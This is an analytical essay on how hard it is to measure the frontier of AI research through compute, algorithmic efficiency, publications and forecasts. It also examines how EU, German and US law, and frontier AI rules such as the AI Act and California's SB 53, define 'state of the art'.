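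Two days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish did not name the models, and since he said "most", some may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably did.

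Nesov previously guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now considers a figure a quarter as large. Part of the problem is that chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the operation count for the same chips running for the same time can differ with the number format.

Compute was a better marker of capability when nearly all of it went into pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts that share at 90–99% when the EU drafted its AI Act. Companies now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, generating training data and training large models that they distil into smaller ones. Many counts omit some of this work, so a distilled model can appear to have needed little compute because the count leaves out the training of the larger model.

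Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why the relationship between compute and capability was so useful. Large training runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which outsiders could track, and scaling laws let them predict roughly how good a model would be from its compute and data. Caputo expected this relationship to break down because pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits. Pretraining sped up in 2026 instead, but the relationship weakened because methods improved so fast. According to 机器之心, Kaplan now considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run.

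Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments. A company's total compute may therefore be a better indicator of the research frontier than the size of its largest training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But these totals normally include the cost of serving customers, so they rise with sales as well as research.

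Spending on compute can give early warning, since companies order chips and build data centres long before they train on them. It shows that a company could train a stronger model, but not whether it has done so. Estimates of a particular model's compute usually come after its release, when outsiders can measure its speed and price. They can also miss a change in method. Nobody could have predicted from pretraining compute that growth on Epoch AI's capability index would almost double in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

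### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed falls from 6 × 10^25 operations to 10^25 in a year, efficiency has risen sixfold. The name is a little misleading because better training data also contributes, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from the capability scores they had calculated for their index. They assumed that

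C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, since Meta had trained each family in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with less compute, by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

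The result depends heavily on k. The first Llama family gives a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With the margins of error, the estimates range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Other estimates vary almost as much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows what this means for a capability that first took 3.6 × 10^26 operations.

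| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^26 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 9 months |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4 months |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a margin of error of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to 1.5 to 64 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year.

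MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains made after pretraining. A reply on LessWrong attributes the result mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have compensated for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When a more efficient model matches either one, the compute saving looks enormous. The saving is real for a company trying to catch up, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the best methods are improving. The reply suggests that following only the most efficient models would give a lower rate, similar to earlier estimates. Ho and colleagues tried something close to this on their own data and got a higher rate, 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

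Evidence also suggests that no single rate of efficiency improvement applies to everyone. The 2024 study implied that models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small model, but could account for a factor of less than ten. Much of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as compute increases. In their tests, for example, transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs, an older network design, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

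Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. If it holds, a university laboratory that tests a new method on a small model may greatly underestimate the method's value to a leading company.

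In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies measure their efficiency every few months, and asks them to publish the data. Without these data, outsiders have to wait for models whose compute they can estimate, so their efficiency figures describe methods that are months or years old.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a faster but much smaller-scale measure. Entrants try to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips, and their methods are public. METR (2026) notes that Muon, an improved procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, came out of this competition and was later used to train two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

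Secret methods leave a larger gap in the published record. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, most data on algorithmic progress comes from analysing papers. Nesov guesses that methods Anthropic began using in 2026 cut the compute needed to train a model to about a third, for example from 3 × 10^26 operations to 10^26. If that is right, Anthropic used methods that no paper described to gain in months what the 2024 study suggests would take a year.

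### Papers and patents

Counts of papers and patents measure how much research people disclose, which is a poor guide to how advanced the best research is. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted about 242,000 AI publications in 2023, up from 102,000 in 2013. Over roughly the same period, the number of AI patents granted each year rose from a few thousand to about 122,500. The 2023 totals came out in April 2025, after o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and nobody could have inferred either model from them.

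Citations are a better measure of influence, but they take years to accumulate and favor different institutions than counts of notable models do. The same Stanford report found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, while universities remained the main source of highly cited research.

Reading the right paper can give early warning of a technique. DeepSeek described its group-scoring algorithm eleven months before it released R1. But a publication count gives that paper the same weight as any other, and some important methods don't first appear in a paper. Keller Jordan, Muon's main developer, for example, introduced it with public code and a blog post.

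Patents usually appear later than papers. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. Google first filed for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, and its researchers published their paper the following month. By the time the application became public in late 2018, OpenAI had built its first GPT model on the design. Companies also have little reason to patent a training method, because they would have to explain it and could hardly tell whether a rival was using it inside a data centre.

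Patent, paper and citation counts are easy to inflate. Chinese local governments subsidised patent applications for years, and China received about 70% of the AI patents granted in 2023, even though American companies had the strongest models that year. Researchers can raise paper counts by splitting one result into several papers, and citation counts by citing one another.

A fall in publications can be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Google DeepMind has reportedly delayed publishing its papers, which might justify a similar but weaker inference. But companies keep so much secret for ordinary commercial reasons that their silence is weak evidence of what they have found.

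### Researchers and forecasters

Experts can use information that databases don't contain, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

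Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI on benchmarks and in competitions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

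| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Olympiad gold, AI experts | 2030 | 2025 |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | 2035 | 2025 |

Experts have also been too optimistic, especially about work outside the laboratory. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In the Swedish mammography trial, which began five years later, at least one radiologist still read every examination.

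Experts can also be wrong about the near future of a technique. Caputo reports that by early 2025 several eminent researchers were predicting that a data shortage would end progress in pretraining. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain found at OpenAI came about a year later.

Forecasters can revise their views within days, but only once they have evidence. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive had hardly changed. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the three, gave a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029.

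Twelve weeks later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They changed their minds after METR reported how much faster Anthropic was progressing and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's scores had begun rising faster in October 2025, so these forecasters, who follow the field closely, learned the extent of the speed-up about a year late. Their August methods were not fully independent of the market either, because one used AI companies' revenue.

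Surveys that include company employees can provide indirect evidence about unreleased work, but employees may not be free to say what they know. They also often own shares in their employers, which gives them a reason to sound confident.

### Technology readiness levels

NASA developed technology readiness levels (TRLs) to describe how close a technology is to practical use. The scale runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has been shown to work in its real environment. A technology that works in the laboratory is at level 4, and a prototype that works in its intended setting is at level 7.

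Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied the scale to AI in a 2020 report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They divided each technology into layers of increasing generality and rated each layer separately, because the level of a technology such as machine translation or household robotics depends on how much it has to do. A robot that vacuums floors was already at level 9, but one that could do household chores in general was still in early research. Across the technologies they examined, narrow versions tended to score high and general ones low.

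This assessment gives a fuller picture than a list of products, since the lower levels include work that nobody sells. It also helps put demonstrations in perspective, because a system can do something impressive once and still be years from reliable use. But assessors can rate only the research they know about, so they can't rate an internal model until its developer discloses it. Experts also need time to produce the assessment, and general-purpose models can quickly make it out of date, since a single new model can change the ratings for translation, programming and question answering on the same day.

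The scale measures maturity, which is different from technical advancement. The regression-based risk scores that courts have used for years could qualify for level 9, while an experimental model that proves new theorems might qualify only for level 4.

### How the indicators compare

| Indicator | Timeliness | Coverage of unreleased work | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one model | usually after release | poor, unless the developer discloses it | moderate, since developers can shift work outside the counted run |
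| Company-wide compute | can precede a model by months | included, but mixed with serving customers | low, since large data centres are hard to hide |
| Algorithmic efficiency | months to years late | poor, since estimates need known models | moderate, since developers choose what to disclose |
| Papers and citations | months for papers, years for citations | only what researchers publish | high |
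| Patents | usually at least 18 months after filing | some, if the company applies | high |
| Surveys of researchers | months to a year late | indirect, through employees | moderate, through wording and choice of participants |
| Individual forecasters | days after new information | only what they learn about | moderate, since companies control much of the information |
| Technology readiness levels | often years between assessments | published prototypes | moderate, since assessors define the task |

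Company-wide compute is the hardest of these indicators to fake, but also the least specific. In April 2026, an observer could have inferred from it that OpenAI had the means to train a model stronger than GPT-5.5. But no indicator in the table would have shown that OpenAI was about to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

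## Laws that look to the market for the state of the art

Courts and regulators often have to decide whether a company took good enough precautions, but they seldom need to know where the research frontier is. They can judge the precautions against what others in the same business normally do, the best technique the company could have obtained, or the most advanced knowledge anyone has.

Many laws use the phrase "state of the art" for such a standard, but its legal meaning is narrower than its everyday one, which is the best and most modern thing of its kind. In *The AI Act, Cybersecurity and the State of the Art*, a set of slides from the University of Luxembourg, Schmitz contrasts the everyday meaning with a legal theory that places the state of the art in the middle of three levels.

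### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

The theory goes back to a dispute about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in Germany. The authorities granted a first partial construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the plant sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if its builder took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something so dangerous, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

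In August 1978 the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1*. The judges explained that a legislature can keep a safety rule up to date with technology by using an open-ended phrase, and they compared three such phrases. The table combines their account with Schmitz's.

| Level | When a technique counts | Does it have to be available? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | most practitioners accept it and it has proved itself in use | yes, but it need not be the best one available |
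| State of the art | it is advanced, even if it lacks general acceptance and a record of use | yes, and it should be at least the best one available to the operator |
| State of science and technology | the latest scientific knowledge supports it | no, and neither cost nor feasibility matters |

The lowest level is the easiest to apply, because an official can find out what most practitioners think or look up a technical standard. Schmitz notes that lawyers presume that standards such as Germany's DIN norms reflect the accepted rules unless somebody proves otherwise. But accepted rules lag behind new technology, as the German Federal Constitutional Court pointed out. A law that refers to the state of the art avoids this lag, but courts and agencies then find it harder to establish the facts because they can no longer rely on majority opinion.

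The Atomic Energy Act is at the highest level, so the authority should refuse the licence if science calls for a precaution that nobody can yet build. The judges held that the probability of an accident must be lower the worse its consequences would be, but they did not demand absolute safety. They also rejected the argument that the Act was too vague. They thought fixed technical rules would soon have been out of date and would have made people less safe, so some legal uncertainty was justified.

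Even the highest level doesn't reach the research frontier, which includes work that companies keep secret, because an authority can't hold a builder to knowledge that neither of them can find.

### Data protection: "available in the market"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places its duties mostly on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Article 25 requires them to build data protection into their systems, and Article 32 requires them to keep the data secure. Under both articles a controller must choose appropriate measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the circumstances of the processing and the risks to people.

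The GDPR does not define "state of the art", but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, interprets the term in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Under the guidelines, controllers must take account of current progress in technology "that is available in the market". A footnote places the state of the art between Kalkar's other two levels and identifies it as the most effective service, technology or product on the market for the purpose.

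The Board added the market test itself, though it presented the test as following from Kalkar. The German judges asked only whether a technique needed general recognition and practical confirmation, and did not mention sale. A technique that had worked well in a pilot project, but that nobody sold, could therefore be state of the art under Kalkar but not under the Board's test. The Board's test is easier to apply, since a controller can survey products more easily than research. It also means a privacy technique can be public for years before controllers have to consider it.

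The Board seems to have been cautious about committing itself. *Response to Consultation*, a reply to its draft, asked whether the Board specifically endorsed a document it had cited as an example on the meaning of "state of the art". In the final version, the Board wrote only that Kalkar "may provide the foundation" for an objective definition.

A duty to take account of the best product is also weaker than a duty to buy it. Schmitz separates an objective step, finding out what the state of the art is, from a subjective one, in which the controller weighs it against cost, context and risk. A small shop that stores delivery addresses and a hospital that stores psychiatric records can choose from the same products but may reasonably buy different ones.

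Cost is the most disputed part of the second step. The draft stated that being unable to bear the costs was no excuse for breaking the law, and the same reply asked why a small company could not use a cheaper measure if it was adequate. The final guidelines partly accept this point. Controllers need not spend disproportionately when a cheaper, effective measure exists, but they may not leave data unprotected because protection is expensive.

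The European Data Protection Board's *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), a short summary for businesses published in February, states the market test more plainly. A controller should consider a better and more protective technology if it is "commercially available". If two measures protect people equally well, the controller may choose the cheaper one. This leaves open whether a controller may choose a cheaper measure that is adequate but somewhat less protective, although the 2020 wording suggests that it could sometimes defend that choice.

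The European Data Protection Board warned in 2020 that a measure that once gave adequate protection may stop doing so as the state of the art advances, and that a controller who fails to keep up may break the law. According to the 2026 summary, organisations should promptply replace old systems that they cannot update to comply. The Board also encourages them to ask their providers about new developments. Providers know their products well, but they have an interest in the answer, and their accounts can be unreliable, as the false claims that American regulators have pursued show.

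Sellers also help write the reference works. The Board's guidelines cite a handbook from TeleTrusT, the German IT security association. TeleTrusT's *State of the art* describes it as a starting point for identifying the measures that the law requires. The handbook is not binding, but auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025). Contributors to the English edition (Bartels, Barth and colleagues, 2023) include employees of the security companies CrowdStrike, Genua and Hornetsecurity. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss the handbook, because few people know more about which products work. But a company benefits if its customers' auditors come to expect a product it sells.

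### Industrial emissions: available and emerging techniques

EU environmental law also relies on the market, but defines availability much more carefully. The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010) requires large industrial plants to apply the "best available techniques" against pollution, and its consolidated text, with amendments from 2024, defines each word. "Techniques" covers the technology and how a plant is designed, built, run and closed down. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate.

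A technique is "available" if it meets several conditions:

- Its developers have brought it to a scale that allows the industry concerned to use it.
- It is economically and technically viable, considering its costs and advantages.
- The plant's operator has reasonable access to it.

The standard can include a technique that no one in the EU uses or produces. A European steelworks could therefore have to match a method that only a plant in Japan uses, as long as the steelworks could reasonably get it. Following established custom in Europe is no defence, which puts the standard at Kalkar's middle level.

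A very expensive product can be state of the art under the GDPR, though its price is one reason for a controller to choose something else. The emissions directive includes cost in its definition of "available", so a technique that is too expensive for the industry does not qualify.

The directive also defines an "emerging technique" as a novel one that, "if commercially developed", could protect health and the environment better than existing techniques, or equally well with greater cost savings. Commercial development therefore separates the techniques that operators must apply from those that authorities only monitor. The directive does not cover research or the testing of new processes.

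Under this scheme, authorities monitor the available techniques, which is the part that data protection law most obviously lacks. For each industry, the European Commission organises an exchange of information and draws up a reference document covering the techniques in use, current emissions, candidates for best available technique and emerging techniques. The formal conclusions include the range of emissions that plants achieve with the best techniques under normal operating conditions. An official who issues a permit can therefore start from published figures, while each controller under the GDPR has to survey the market alone.

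In 2024 the EU extended the conclusions to emerging techniques, including the emission levels that plants achieve with them, and added a chapter on innovation that provides for an innovation centre and for testing. This arrangement keeps a public record of techniques not yet on the market without requiring every operator to adopt them. It suits industries in which a plant runs for decades, but a reference document of this kind would be hard to keep current for general-purpose AI, where the best model on sale can change several times a year.

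### Product liability: what anyone could have known

EU product liability law measures the state of the art by scientific and technical knowledge rather than by the market. Under a 1985 directive, a producer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the producer was not careless. The producer can escape liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risks defence.

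The United Kingdom worded the defence differently in its own law, requiring a producer to show that a maker of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this excused producers who had followed the normal precautions of their industry, and took the UK to court.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action, mainly because the Commission had not shown that British courts would misapply the rule. But the court agreed that the test is the objective state of knowledge in any field, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than industry practice. A producer cannot defend itself by showing that it and its competitors had not heard of the relevant research.

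The judges added that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, a limit the directive does not spell out. They did not define "accessible", and BIICL's case summary, *Commission v UK*, notes that they left the difficulties of interpretation to national courts. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* discusses the Advocate General's example of research published in Manchuria, which producers elsewhere could hardly have found. Digital search has made such cases rarer, so the requirement now covers much more knowledge than it did in 1997.

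The accessibility test puts the standard slightly below Kalkar's highest level, but well above any standard that depends on products. This defence also concerns whether anybody could have found out that a product was dangerous, whereas the GDPR and the emissions directive concern which protective measure an organisation should use. A producer can lawfully sell an old-fashioned product if it is safe enough.

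The defence is controversial because someone injured by an undiscoverable defect gets nothing from the producer. A study for the European Commission still found good grounds for keeping it. According to the study, the defence makes innovation less risky, probably helps keep insurance costs stable, and pushes firms to keep up with the latest knowledge, because they can use it only when a defect was undiscoverable.

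The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It keeps the defence but expands "product" to include software and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance points out in *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024). The relevant knowledge can now also include what people learn after launch, while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has such control. The developer of a hosted model may therefore have to follow research for as long as it offers the model.

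Under the new directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one is already on sale or comes out later. Without this rule, every new release might expose the makers of older software to claims. A court may still find the older product defective on other grounds, such as a failure to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

Internal models are not necessarily exempt. A "manufacturer" can be someone who develops a product for their own use, and a product can go into service through its first commercial use in the EU, even if it never goes on sale. If an internal model injured someone there, its developer could apparently be liable. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Such evidence matters for the accessibility test, because a developer could hardly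 argue that nobody was able to discover the defect if its own unpublished tests had revealed it.

The rules will differ between member states, which may keep existing laws that deny producers the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new laws of this kind for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

### *The T.J. Hooper*: when a whole industry lags

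In negligence cases, American courts often consider what others in the same trade do. The best-known limit on this comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey.

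The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. The master of another tug heard the gist of the morning forecast, noticed that the barometer was falling and took shelter, and three other tows followed. The evening forecast was worse. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he too would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like it, but neither tug's master heard it because their personal radios, the only ones on board, did not work.

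The tugs' owner could point out that most of the industry did no better, since only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left that to their crews. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, rejected this defense. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must decide for themselves what care requires, and some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

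Hand had good evidence that the precaution was reasonable. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, it gave the tugs warnings they could not get otherwise, and several masters had acted on a forecast that same day. He also had no uniform custom to overrule. Some operators had thought the device necessary, so Hand could conclude that they were right and "the others too slack".

The case itself was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have since cited it in many kinds of disputes about negligence and dangerous products. Many treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. A later Vermont decision cites the case alongside *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not require the test. But courts are usually reluctant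 to overrule a trade, and in 1996 another federal appeal court read Hand's opinion as meaning that they need a good reason to find that a whole industry has lagged.

The decision fits Kalkar's middle level. A defendant cannot rely on custom if a better device was available, but Hand's reasoning depends on the device being on sale, cheap and dependable. That reasoning gives little support to a claim that a company should have used something that existed only in a laboratory.

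### One privacy technique under all these rules

Suppose researchers publish a technique that lets hospitals release patient statistics with much less risk of anyone identifying an individual. One vendor sells software based on the paper, but only the vendor itself uses it. A hospital keeps using an older method, as its peers do, and an outsider identifies some of its patients. The table shows how the technique would probably count under each law, first if only the paper existed and then if the vendor's product were also on sale. The emissions directive does not cover software, so its row applies the directive's definitions by analogy.

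| Standard | Paper only | Paper and one vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | does not count | does not count |
| GDPR, on the Board's reading | probably does not count | the hospital must consider it |
| Emissions directive, by analogy | emerging | available, if hospitals can get it at a viable cost |
| US negligence law | unlikely to count | may count, if it is cheap and reliable |
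| State of science and technology | counts | counts |
| Product liability defence | counts if it reveals a defect | the same |

Under the GDPR, the vendor's launch immediately changes the hospital's position, even though scientific knowledge has stayed the same. The hospital would not automatically have to buy the product. It could argue that the price was out of proportion to the benefit, or that it lacked good evidence that the software worked outside the paper's experiments. The Board does not require a minimum number of sellers or users, so the fact that nobody else used the product would be a poor reason by itself for declining it. However, the Board expects much stronger measures for sensitive data such as health records, so the hospital would be in a far better position if it had looked at the product and recorded its reasons for declining.

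The same fact would matter more in an American court. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one company had equipped its tugs with radios, and other masters had shown the value of forecasts. Here only the vendor has experience of the product, and the vendor has a financial interest in praising it. A patient's lawyers would need independent tests showing that the software was affordable and would have prevented this harm. If they had such tests, the hospital could not win merely by showing that every other hospital used the old method.

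A vendor with three employees might be unable to equip a whole health system. Under the emissions directive's definition, its technique would then arguably still be emerging, despite being on sale. The GDPR guidelines have no such condition about scale, though a hospital that the vendor had turned away could reasonably say that the product was not available to it. Restricted releases raise the same problem. Organisations outside Anthropic's chosen group could not have bought access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, however useful it would have been for securing their data.

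Product liability would concern the maker of the hospital's old software. That software would not be defective merely because a better product existed. But if the paper also explained how to identify patients from statistics produced with the old method, the maker could no longer claim that the weakness was undiscoverable. A single accessible paper could be enough to defeat that claim. The patients might still recover nothing under the new directive, which covers the destruction or corruption of data but not disclosure as such. They would need to have suffered some other recognised damage, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. Their rights under data protection law would be unaffected.

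Kalkar's ladder assumes that a technique is known before it is sold, and sold before it is common. The privacy technique followed that order, but OpenAI's o1 was on sale for four months before any public paper adequately explained how to train such a model. If the vendor had likewise sold its software without publishing the method, the GDPR result would be much the same, because the Board's definition covers products as well as techniques, though the hospital would find it harder to judge whether the software worked. If the vendor had kept both the method and the software to itself, none of these rules would have required the hospital to use them, however much better they were.

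## How rules for frontier AI define the frontier

Laws on privacy, pollution and product liability use the state of the art to judge precautions. Rules for frontier AI often do the same, but they must also define which models are advanced enough to need special precautions. Lawmakers, officials and companies have used several criteria to do this.

| Rule | What it compares AI with | Status in December 2026 |
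|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the "generally acknowledged state of the art" | applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | the most advanced general-purpose models | in application since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety methods | the forefront of research, governance and technology | voluntary; published in July 2025 |
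| California's SB 53 | 10^26 training operations | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 training operations | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US export rule on model weights | the best open-weight model | withdrawn in May 2025 |
| China's draft export controls | published technology | proposed in October 2026 |

### Two standards in the AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk category covers systems used in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Providers of these systems must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight, taking account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" seem to put this standard near the lowest of the three levels in the Kalkar decision, at which a technique counts only once most practitioners accept it. A company that sells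 software for ranking job applicants would therefore need to know the accepted ways of testing for bias, but probably not a method presented at a conference last month.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of European technical standards. Those standards matter because they are the easiest place for a company to learn what the field generally acknowledges. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some products may therefore keep using old techniques for years without breaking the Act.

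The Act holds general-purpose models to a much more demanding comparison. It places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes the main test, which is whether a model has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

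This standard changes as the frontier advances. A model that qualified in 2024 could later drop out of the category as better ones appear, without any amendment to the law. But the standard relies on recorded capabilities, and the Act does not specify whether a developer's private test results count. An official who has only public benchmarks will in practice compare a new model with existing products.

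In an introduction on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter similarly describe its duties as applying to the most advanced models on the EU market, and give o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Naming products was reasonable because the chairs were explaining who had to comply, but their examples would have been wrong as a list of the most advanced models in existence. OpenAI and Google announced their unreleased Olympiad models within two weeks of the Code's publication.

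### Counting training operations

Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore learn of a model before it is available to customers.

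*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains why lawmakers like compute thresholds. Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts, so it knows early which rules will apply. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can easily stop serving its purpose.

The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice say that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations already covers too many models. In commentary reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), they explain that they assumed the chapter would apply to about five to 15 providers, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* relays a rough calculation by Jack Clark,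 a co-founder of Anthropic, that a training run of this size cost $7 million to $10 million, which many companies far from the frontier can afford. The Commission can change the threshold so that it continues to "reflect the state of the art", and the chairs urged it to use this power, to let providers contest the presumption quickly, and to consider thresholds based on capability.

California's SB 53 has the opposite problem. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning and other later training. But according to McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, the definition excludes some of the world's most capable models, even though their developer is based in California. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above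 the threshold, but SB 53's duties mostly concern frontier models, and the company could argue that those duties don't cover its more efficient models. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, though the legislature would have to adopt any change.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a partial solution. *Legal Considerations* describes how the bill's May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered an efficient model from 2026, but because its standard stayed at the 2024 level, it would eventually have covered cheap and ordinary models too. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this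 test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only narrow the definition. The governor then vetoed the bill.

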